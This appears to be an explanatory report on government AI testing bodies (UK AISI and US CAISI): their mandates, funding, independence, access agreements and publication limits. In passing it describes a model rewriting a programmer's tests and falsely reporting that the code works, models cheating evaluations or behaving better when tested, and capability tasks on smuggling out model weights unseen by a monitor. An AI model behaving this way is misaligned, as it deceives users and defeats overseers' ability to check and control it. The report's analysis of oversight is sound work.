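# Government AI safety institutes as neutral testers of released AI models

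## Who tests AI models for governments, and what makes a tester credible?

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and tell officials what the models can do and how they might cause harm. The British and American governments each set one up in November 2023. A year later, in *Our First Year*, the British institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, counted ten such bodies in an international network. These institutes are state testers, meaning parts of government that run the tests themselves, whereas a regulator would usually set rules and leave the testing to companies.

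### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded as the AI Safety Institute, which succeeded a government taskforce on frontier AI. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) explains why the government set it up. Most testing of the strongest models took place inside the companies that built them, without a common standard, and governments and other outsiders could not verify the results. The government therefore saw a role for itself in "providing external evaluations independent of commercial pressures". It also argued that only a state can run some national security tests, because they draw on very sensitive knowledge.

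The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later, he wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025, *Letter AI Security Institute*).

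The institute is large by the standards of the field. The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists funding of £66 million per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing power worth over £1.5 billion. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million in October.

Its place in government is less settled. The institute developed within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Andy Burnham's new government decided in 2026 to disband. Computer Weekly reported that members of the House of Lords asked whether the institute could keep up its momentum while a new business and science department was being set up. In October the institute was a joint issuer of the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Yet at the end of November,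 when the institute's directors published a message to the prime minister (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), its website still listed it as part of the old department.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American body started as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Its first job, according to a news article reproduced by Longterm Wiki, was to support the duties that President Biden's executive order on AI had given to Commerce. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would stay within the agency. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change, and its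 president called it a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

The agency got its third name in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the new name by 12 October. All three names refer to the same body, and CAISI remains the most convenient.

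CAISI has a small budget and staff. Congress set aside $10 million for it within $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts its funding for the year at about $15 million, because CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The loan probably explains why published comparisons with Britain disagree. Transformer gives UK AISI almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, counts only the $10 million and puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The same story reports that CAISI has no permanent leader and that the head of NIST is also its acting director.

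### Neither one regulates or certifies

Neither institute can order a developer to do anything. The British institute's founding paper ruled out any role as a regulator and any responsibility for release decisions. In October 2025, a member of the Lords asked whether UK AISI might gain binding powers, and the minister answered that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Lutnick said of the American centre in May 2025 that people want somewhere to go to ask whether a model is safe, but "we're not going to regulate it" (ETCentric, *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

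Both therefore depend on voluntary agreements, in which developers give testers access without being legally required to. CAISI has such agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It has also renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Neither institute certifies models as safe. The British paper states that the institute's tests will not designate any system as "safe". A year later, Ilott and Leung write that the tests are not "government safety certificates" and that the institute never endorses a particular model. This is easy to forget in a dispute. If a developer announces that a state tester examined its model, the public learns that a test took place but not what the result was.

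### What each institute has to look for

Both mandates cover weapons and hacking, but they differ on misaligned behaviour, which means a model acting against what its users or developers intend. For example, a programmer might ask a model to fix some code so that it passes a set of checks, and the model might rewrite the checks and report that the code now works. Deceiving a user and exceeding instructions also count as misaligned behaviour.

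CAISI's current mandate, published on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, is to serve as industry's main point of contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. In those evaluations it "will focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mandate mentions covert malicious behaviour only in connection with foreign adversaries' systems, where it is listed alongside backdoors and foreign influence. CAISI must also compare American systems with those of adversaries and, unusually for a testing body, guard against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments.

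The words "such as" leave the list of risks open, so the text does not forbid CAISI from studying whether an American model deceives its users. But the mandate does not direct it to look for misaligned behaviour in American models. CAISI has done some related work, and the same page links to a research post on models that cheat in evaluations.

For UK AISI it is. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, which techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) dates to 6 May 2025, has six risk areas:

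- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, which covers research skills that could also serve a weapons-maker
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience
- human influence, such as manipulation and deception

The team on autonomous systems studies whether models can get round the controls that people place on them. It also aims to explore "the propensity of these models to engage in severely misaligned actions". The agenda's examples of such actions are catastrophic harm and attempts to escape human control permanently. A model that fudges a programmer's checks is a much milder case, though the institute also lists alignment, meaning how reliably AI systems behave as intended, among its research areas. The institute in London is therefore a natural place to seek a government tester's view on a report of deception, but it is doubtful whether the one in Washington is.

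### Kinds of test

Much of the confusion about what a government tester has shown comes from mixing up different kinds of tests. One difference is whether the model has been released, meaning that outsiders can already use it through an app, a paid interface or a download. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its trained parameters, so CAISI could assess it without asking Z.ai. Testing a model before release requires the developer's consent. CAISI can examine an unfinished Google model only because Google has agreed to it.

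A capability test measures what a model can do when pushed. UK AISI has built 50 tasks to test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. One checks whether the system can smuggle out a model's weights (its trained parameters) while completing a legitimate job, without a second language model noticing. A success proves that the system can do this but doesn't show whether it ever would.

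That takes a propensity test, which measures what a model tends to do when nobody asks it to misbehave. The matching experiment would give the system the same job and access, never mention the weights, and record whether it tries to obtain them anyway. Such tests are harder to get right because a model may recognise that it is being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in ordinary use. A parliamentary question in March 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dealt separately with the ability of AI to evade human control and the propensity of models to take misaligned actions. The minister's reply opened with UK AISI's work on measuring capabilities.

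Other tests check a model's safeguards, which are the filters and training that stop it from helping with harmful requests. Testers make such requests and see whether the model helps. UK AISI and its government partners wrote questions seeking technical help with crime, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. They reworded the questions many times, put them to various models and had a language model grade every answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. Many substantial answers would suggest weak refusal training. The institute acknowledges that the test used only text, allowed a single exchange per question and measured whether the model complied but not how good its help was.

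The embezzlement test checks whether a model helps when a person asks for something harmful, not whether it does harm without being asked. A state tester could therefore find that a model refuses every criminal request and still have no evidence about a complaint that it lies to programmers about their code. Anyone who cites a government test to rebut such a complaint needs to say whether it tested responses to harmful requests or unprompted misbehaviour.

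### Why people want a neutral judge

Many reports of misaligned behaviour in released models come from nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Palisade Research, and some of these groups have a stated mission to warn the public about AI. A sceptic can argue that such groups will find danger because they are looking for it. Contractors, which test models for a fee, attract the opposite suspicion, that they will understate danger, because the developer usually pays them. A government institute seems to avoid both problems because it has no product to sell and taxpayers fund it whatever it finds.

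In 2023, the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote of "publicly accountable evaluations" and suggested that UK AISI could act as a trusted intermediary between companies and everyone else. But UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, also describe themselves in ways that are hard to reconcile with judging companies' models. UK AISI's research agenda calls it an independent technical partner to the AI laboratories, and CAISI is industry's point of contact. Partners can be honest with each other, but an institute that relies on a company's goodwill for access may risk that access by publishing embarrassing results.

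Whether the state tester deserves more belief than a nonprofit or a contractor is hard to answer in one go, because credibility is several things at once. Five criteria cover most of what people argue about, and they apply to any tester, public or private:

1. Competence is having the staff, methods and computing power to find what is there. A weak tester's clean result may only mean that it missed the problem.
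2. Access is what the tester gets to examine and for how long: the public product only, or also an unreleased version, one without safeguards, or the model's internal workings.
3. Independence is freedom from anyone who wants a particular answer. It has three parts, since the pressure can come from developers, from politicians or from a cause that the tester's own staff and funders hold dear.
4. Freedom to publish is the ability to release a finding, including an unwelcome one, without a developer or a minister being able to block it.
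5. Checkability is whether other people can repeat the test or at least inspect the evidence, such as the prompts, the model's full responses and the scoring rules.

A tester's competence and independence sometimes conflict, because the people best able to test frontier models have often worked for a company that builds them. UK AISI's chief scientist and research director, for example, have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their experience supports the institute's claim to competence but also raises a fair question about its independence.

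CAISI does well on competence but badly on freedom to publish. Transformer describes its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* credits CAISI with consistently rigorous evaluations, though the paper also argues that the country needs something better resourced. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

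NIST still issues guidance under the centre's new name, including a draft on how to evaluate the uplift that AI gives its users, which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. General advice on testing is of little use to someone who wants to know whether a particular model misbehaved, and an expert report on that model doesn't help them unless the government publishes it.

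## Why might a state tester be believed where a nonprofit or contractor is not?

Supporters of government institutes give five reasons to believe an institute over a nonprofit or a contractor. An institute has no product to sell and no donors to please, it answers to elected politicians, it can use classified knowledge, developers take it seriously, and it can pay for large tests. All five have some merit, but they help most with questions about weapons and hacking, and much less when someone reports that a released model deceives its users.

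### The supporters' case

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute argues that outside testers "will often have legitimacy through their independence and absence of conflicts of interest". The institute also applies this argument to choosing which risks to test for, which matters because a company that picks its own tests can leave out the awkward ones without falsifying anything.

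This argument is a reason to trust a state tester over the developer or a contractor that the developer pays, but not over a nonprofit that takes no money from developers, because the institute is describing evaluations by "governments or other third parties". Of the benefits it lists, only the use of national security knowledge is unique to state bodies. To rank a government institute above a nonprofit, a supporter also has to claim that donors sway the nonprofit's findings and that ministers don't sway the institute's.

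Accountability does separate an institute from a nonprofit. Members of Parliament and of Congress can question the people in charge and cut the budget, while voters have no say over METR. But the same chain of command lets politicians interfere. After the June 2026 ban on CAISI's reports, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials, asking them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". Congress pays for CAISI, yet Budd's letter cited a newspaper as its source for the ban, and elected politicians can't hold a tester to account for results they never see.

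Access to classified knowledge is the strongest of the five reasons, where it applies. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the expertise that national security tests need as "uniquely held" by bodies like CAISI and UK AISI and the agencies they work with. UK AISI explains that to judge whether a model would help an attacker, testers have to trace the steps from the model's answer to real harm, which often takes very sensitive information about methods and the people who might use them. A nonprofit would struggle to get this information.

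But a programmer doesn't need a security clearance to prove that a model rewrote the checks and lied about it, since the evidence is in the code and the conversation. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, made a similar distinction in *Reflections on AISI*, which announced his departure. Developers agree on the details of some threats, such as people seeking a model's help with biological weapons, and have defences in place, so the institute can concentrate on breaking those defences. On the loss of control over AI systems, Irving sees "wide disagreement about the plausibility of the threat and its details", which secret intelligence is unlikely to settle.

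Outsiders can find real faults in AI models, even faults that involve weapons. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) mentions academics in Italy who used poetry to trick a model into giving bomb-related instructions.

At least in Britain, the state institute has standing with developers. UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star. The institute now says it has "privileged access" to how the companies develop their models. The effect shows in system cards, the reports that developers publish on tests of their own models. Transformer noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none from CAISI, its US counterpart. CAISI may have reported some privately,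 but being part of the developers' own government has evidently not given it the same visibility.

CAISI's supporters still speak well of its reputation. Budd called NIST's experts "a trusted resource, for America's top AI innovators", and the Federation of American Scientists credits CAISI with "strong credibility with industry and government stakeholders". Both statements are about what companies and officials think. Developers have their own reasons to welcome government tests. Microsoft, for example, hopes the tests will build public trust in advanced AI. A company's approval therefore won't reassure someone who already suspects that the government and the companies are too close.

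House members made a better argument in a 2026 letter on CAISI's funding, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation. They called NIST "a trusted and impartial leader" and pointed to its more than a century of work on technical standards. That record is a good reason to expect careful measurement from CAISI, but a weaker guide to how NIST will behave when a measurement embarrasses a large American company in a field the White House watches closely.

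Money matters because thorough tests are slow. UK AISI has described three tiers of testing. The first, an automated screening, takes one or two weeks, including quality checks and a report. If it finds something worrying, staff spend another week or two probing the model by hand and devising new attacks. The deepest tier takes several weeks and can include studies of whether people do a dangerous task better with the model than with an internet search. The institute also designs its experiments and report formats before it gets the model, so that a tight release date affects the quality of the work less.

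Few charities could afford all of this, but CAISI may not be able to either. Its $10 million from Congress has not grown in three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman whose bill would write CAISI into law, thinks it needs about $100 million a year, but his bill provides $20 million. Many complaints about a released model can be checked without much money, because anyone with a paid account can try to reproduce the behaviour.

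### What else a government wants

A government with nothing to sell can still have a lot at stake, because it may be promoting its AI industry, buying from the developers it tests and competing with other states at the same time.

The British government was open from the start about wanting its institute to help promote AI. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in 2023 that by making advanced AI safer, the institute would "pave the way for increased adoption" in Britain. In August 2025 the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that she would split her time between the two jobs and answer to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025)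 described the advisory role as helping the country capture the benefits of AI while preparing for its risks, as the government began carrying out a plan to use AI to raise growth and public-sector productivity.

None of this shows that Leung or anyone else softened a test. Transformer counts her closeness to the prime minister as a strength because it helps the institute's findings get heard by decision-makers. But a state tester should face the same questions a contractor would if its technology chief also advised on how to spread the product it was testing.

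CAISI's duties are more openly commercial. Its mandate from NIST makes it industry's point of contact and requires it to work with NIST staff "to ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI stands for super intelligence). Standards are agreed technical rules, for example on how to measure a model's security, and companies gain when the rules match what they already do. CAISI therefore has a reason to want American models to look good abroad. Its parent, the Commerce Department, has a similar bias because the department's primary mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy or State, because that mission could conflict with safety.

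Being a customer can make a government more or less willing to find faults in an AI model. The British government was already running AI trials for breast cancer diagnosis in the National Health Service when it founded its AI safety institute, and it has since signed memoranda with AI companies. A government that plans to use a model widely has good reason to test it honestly, because it wants to know about faults before it signs a contract. Once hospitals and benefit offices are using the model, a minister may be less keen to hear that it deceives people.

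Rivalry is clearest in the praise CAISI gets from its supporters. Budd commended it for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones, and for publishing security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek so that businesses "can avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Those reports may be accurate, but a tester whose political support depends partly on finding fault with foreign products has less to gain from publishing the faults of domestic ones.

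A government can also quarrel with a company whose models it tests. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take its newest models offline, as Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported. The White House said that one of the models had reached an organisation tied to the Chinese Communist Party. A source familiar with the administration's thinking also complained to Axios that Anthropic had not tried hard enough to "appreciate the ideological differences". CAISI seems to have tested the model days before, according to Transformer, though its results had little influence on the outcome. If CAISI had published a harsh report on Anthropic that month, many readers would have seen it as part of the quarrel, even if the tests were sound.

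Apart from quarrels like this one, most of these interests favour leniency towards a government's own industry. When a state tester publishes something damaging about a domestic model, the finding is more believable because it goes against those interests. The tester's silence about a domestic model is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Are the staff any different?

People who suspect nonprofit evaluators of looking for danger largely distrust their staff. The institutes are open to the same suspicion because many of their technical staff come from the same places. UK AISI describes its technical staff as coming from "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs". Leung led the governance team at OpenAI. Irving, who came from DeepMind, is leaving the institute to start a nonprofit that will do alignment research, and will stay on as an adviser.

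The American centre has hired from the same companies. Christiano came from OpenAI. Collin Burns left Anthropic to become CAISI's director in April 2026 and held the post for four days. The White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

Directors have more varied backgrounds. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was previously a vice president at MITRE, a technology research nonprofit, and before that ran the Energy Department's Office of Science. Adam Beaumont, who became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. So some of the institutes' leaders come from government science and intelligence, while their researchers could as easily work for a nonprofit or a developer, and some have.

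One critic thinks this overlap disqualifies them. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a member of the campaign group ControlAI, treats the testers UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research as one cluster and argues that none is really independent, because they depend on the AI companies for access, help with the companies' public relations and belong to the same social circle. It cites as evidence that the American institute's head of AI safety once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive. A sympathetic commenter described evaluators and laboratories as "all the same big social cluster, with similar beliefs and worldviews" and wished for a competent testing group with no ties to it.

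Other commenters objected. One pointed out that the shared house was nine years ago. Another replied that expertise is rare, and that financial regulators also hire from Wall Street because they need people who understand the markets. On this view, critics should look for bad decisions by the testers rather than scrutinize their friendships. The author answered that a few senior hires from industry can be good, but the whole pattern is the problem.

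People who can test these models are scarce, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that they could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reported. He wants the government to recruit them for "tours of duty", which is probably the only way to get them. But testers who expect to return to a company when their tour ends have a reason not to offend it.

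Irving's experience suggests that employers influence what researchers notice. At DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside an AI company. He now calls this "a bad take" and partly blames his "AI lab blinders". He also writes that the institute's work is sometimes good because it is part of the government and sometimes because it is an independent research organisation full of talented people. Testing a released model for deception depends on talent, which a nonprofit can also have.

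The ControlAI critic believes evaluators are too gentle with the companies, whereas people who dismiss nonprofit reports usually think evaluators exaggerate. If either complaint is about the evaluators' background and outlook, it also applies to much of UK AISI's technical staff. It would be inconsistent to reject a METR report because of who its staff associate with but accept a UK AISI report from people with the same history. There may be other good reasons to prefer the UK AISI report, such as deeper access or a larger experiment.

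Some critics worry about political networks as well as social ones. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that an adviser in President Biden's White House had hired staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. The adviser and the staff had ties to a nonprofit that a major investor in Anthropic funds. However, the report concerns policy staff and is not evidence about the testers at NIST.

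### Whom the public trusts

Several polls in 2025 and 2026 asked Americans who should test or oversee AI. None asked whom people would believe if a government institute and a nonprofit disagreed about a model, and none put the question to AI experts.

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes the survey that came closest to answering this question, a nationally representative Gallup poll from 2025. The poll asked who should run safety tests before AI systems are released. Independent experts got 72%, the government 48% and each company 37%. People could evidently choose more than one, since the figures add up to more than 100%. The result is weaker evidence against state testers than it looks, because "independent experts" is a flattering label that could cover a university, a charity or a paid auditor. Some respondents might even have included government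 scientists.

Fathom's *AI Governance*, a national survey from spring 2026, found a similar ranking of whom Americans trust to govern AI. Independent experts led with 71%, followed by technology companies with 61%, federal agencies with 51% and elected officials with 37%. Fathom groups nonprofits with independent experts as the most trusted to ensure guardrails on AI. It argues for giving third-party experts a bigger role in oversight, so this result suits its position, but the gap between agencies and elected officials suggests that a state tester loses trust when people see it as an arm of the politicians above it.

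Government testing is popular when pollsters ask about it alone. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents read that government experts had been working with companies to test advanced models before release, along with a summary of the arguments for and against. Of these voters, 59% supported such tests, 23% opposed them and 18% were unsure. Support was higher among Republicans (65%) than Democrats (56%). But the question described tests for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and did not mention models that deceive their users.

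A week later, during the dispute over Anthropic's models, Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether "the model" was safe. The government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, while 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. The margin of error was 2.8 points. Among Republicans, the government led by 38% to 9%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). The question did not offer a third party as an answer, but in another question 89% supported making companies submit their most powerful systems to independent evaluators before deployment.

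The government ranked ahead of a company in Verasight's poll, but companies ranked ahead of federal agencies in Fathom's. The wording probably explains much of the difference. Fathom asked about governing AI in general, while Verasight asked about one company in a public fight over one model. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a spring 2025 RAND survey of 2,000 adults on whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", which the researchers interpreted as having no opinion. Most people have never had to choose between testers, and their answers depend on the question.

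British polls are weak evidence of how far the public would trust UK AISI, because they cover attitudes to regulators and UK AISI is not one. NatCen, a social research organisation, found that 58% of the public thought an independent regulator should ensure that AI is used safely. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports an Ada Lovelace Institute poll in which 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers.

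## What do agreements with developers let an institute test and say?

If several programmers complain that a model they pay for rewrites their tests and then reports that the code works, a government institute can do much of the work of investigating the complaint without asking the developer. An agreement with the developer lets the institute examine the model more closely than customers can, but it can also limit what the institute says afterwards.

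### What a tester can do without asking

If the model is open-weight, the institute downloads the parameters and runs them on its own computers. It can give the model the same coding task a thousand times without the developer knowing. It can also train the model further, for example to remove its refusals, and examine its internal activity as it runs. The download doesn't normally include the training data or earlier versions of the model, so the institute still can't examine everything the developer can.

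A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers reach it through an app or a paid interface. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, call this black-box access, because the tester can see only the questions sent to the model and its answers. This access is enough to repeat the programmers' experiment, but the developer can record the institute's questions and learn what its tests look like. The AI Security Institute therefore wants companies to guarantee that they won't log its questions. The developer can also change the product from one week to the next. A tester who attacks the model's safeguards through an ordinary account may be banned, although a coding job is unlikely to cause that.

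Some tests of a closed model need things that only the developer can supply:

- a version without filters or refusal training, to find out what the model could do if they failed
- the full reasoning that the model writes before it answers, which some developers hide from customers or only summarise
- earlier versions, to find out when in training a behaviour appeared
- internal signals, such as the score that a filter gives to each message

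UK AISI has asked for a "helpful only" version of each model, which complies with any request, as well as the version customers will get. It also wants to switch safeguards on and off, train the model further, talk regularly with the company's own testers and see their results. Its main reason is that it can't otherwise measure the full extent of a model's capabilities.

That reason applies less to the programmers' complaint. They used the ordinary product, so that is the right version to test, and one without safeguards might behave differently. The hidden reasoning would help more, because it might show whether the model had detected that the code still failed before it reported success. But an institute doesn't need that reasoning to establish how often the model makes false reports.

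### Why keep quiet about a product on sale?

Before a release, there is a clear reason for confidentiality, since even the model's existence may be a trade secret. After the release, an institute may still know things that the company has not made public. If its staff found a flaw by watching a filter's scores, a full write-up would reveal how the filter works, and it would also help criminals if the company had not yet fixed the flaw.

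Institutes also withhold some information. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, wrote that it keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the results. A developer that knew the questions could train its next model to pass the test.

UK AISI has strict internal rules to protect companies' secrets. It gives each main company and each pre-release exercise its own code name, and only people on a named list can see the material. Developers have reason to insist on such care. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google supported, list theft of the model, stolen login details and accidental exposure among the risks of outside testing. They studied private evaluators, but a government tester with the same access could leak the same secrets.

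Whatever its agreement requires, an institute may also stay quiet because it hopes to see the company's next model early. The other reasons for staying quiet don't justify withholding a finding about the programmers' complaint, because a test run through a paid account uses no trade secrets and the news that a model lies about its code doesn't help anyone build a weapon. The institute could publish what it found unless the text of its agreement restricted what it could say even about public products.

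### The American agreements

The American institute announced its first two agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to the company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and each company would also research together how to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart in giving the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

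The British and American governments were already sharing test results. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* noted that the British institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and passed the results to the Americans. Both governments and the developer can therefore have a finding that has not been made public.

On 5 May 2026 the centre, by then called CAISI, also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described the terms in similar language, with evaluations before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. It also said that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, that evaluators from across government may take part, and that the agreements support testing in classified settings. CAISI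 had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models still unreleased.

NIST also announced that it had renegotiated the older partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The changes are not public. In 2024 NIST described safety research "across a range of risk areas", while in 2026 it stressed national security. This shift fits the centre's new mandate, but press releases are weak evidence of what the agreements require.

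Both announcements summarize the agreements without reproducing them. They leave out the terms that matter most in a dispute over a released model: what CAISI must keep confidential, whether a developer can review a report before it comes out, and whether CAISI can publish if the developer objects. The memoranda may give CAISI complete freedom on these points or none, and outsiders can't tell from what NIST has published.

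Freedom-of-information requests have not filled the gap so far. The best-documented request concerns a related arrangement. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. The White House announced at the start of August that the framework was complete but would not disclose its contents or name the companies that had agreed to it. On 7 August the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four federal offices for the full text, the names of the companies and the legal authority behind the framework (*Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight*, 2026). It also asked about a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the same order had created.

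By 1 September none of the four had produced a record, according to *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (El-Mallawany, 2026), which accompanied the group's lawsuit. The Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau had not acknowledged the request. The White House science office had replied that it couldn't accept requests as attachments and asked the group to paste the text into an email. Fewer than four weeks had passed, though, and El-Mallawany writes that ordinary requests routinely take many months or longer.

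None of the four offices was NIST, and the group did not ask for CAISI's memoranda. In an earlier request to NIST, *AISIC meeting minutes and agendas*, the journalist Feathers asked for records of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and the request is marked as completed. But that request covered the consortium's minutes, not contracts with developers. Neither case shows whether NIST would release the memoranda, in full or redacted, on request.

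### The British agreements and what Britain publishes

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published one relevant document, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025). It sets out a broad partnership covering security and the government's plan to benefit from AI, but it is not a testing agreement. DSIT's press release (2025) described the memorandum as "voluntary, not legally binding".

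UK AISI signed a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind, which both sides announced on the same day. The company had worked with the institute on testing since November 2023, and the memorandum extended the partnership to more basic research, such as how to monitor a model's written reasoning. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, promise access to Google DeepMind's proprietary models and data, along with joint reports and publications. AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* also mentions joint publications. This commitment to openness is firmer than any in the American announcements. However, both sides normally have to agree on the wording of a joint paper, so joint papers suit research on methods better than a verdict on one of Google's own products.

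The best guide to the testing itself is the policy that the AI Safety Institute published in February 2024. The institute aims to publish "a select portion of our evaluation results", with restrictions on information that is proprietary, sensitive or related to national security, and "sensitive" could cover a great deal. It also wrote that it didn't have the capacity to test every released model, so many go untested for lack of capacity rather than because of secrecy. It would choose models by how likely they were to have harmful capabilities, judging partly by the computing power used in training and by how widely available the model would be. It would consider both openly released and closed systems.

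The institute has published more in some cases than in others. Its first results, in May 2024, covered five models identified only as red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers couldn't tell which products these were or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. A customer therefore couldn't use the results to judge a particular model. The institute was more open about OpenAI's o1, which it tested with its US counterpart before the model's release in December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* named the model, summarised the findings in each area and linked to a longer technical report. In April 2026 the institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. Even so, The Star reported the following month that the institute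 shares a lot of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

The government won't always say which models the institute has tested. In a parliamentary question answered in January 2026, it was asked whether the institute, which had early access to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3, had received the same access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models the institute is testing or can access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that the institute aims to publish results where those sensitivities allow (Parallel Parliament).

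Officials have been more willing to name tests, despite the sensitivities, when they had good news. In May 2026 the same minister told the Commons that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, and he named Mythos, according to Westminster Brief. Later that year, reporters asked about claims that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model the week before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

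### What deep access has bought

The companies provide the most detailed evidence of what these partnerships achieve. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both described flaws the two institutes had found in their products.

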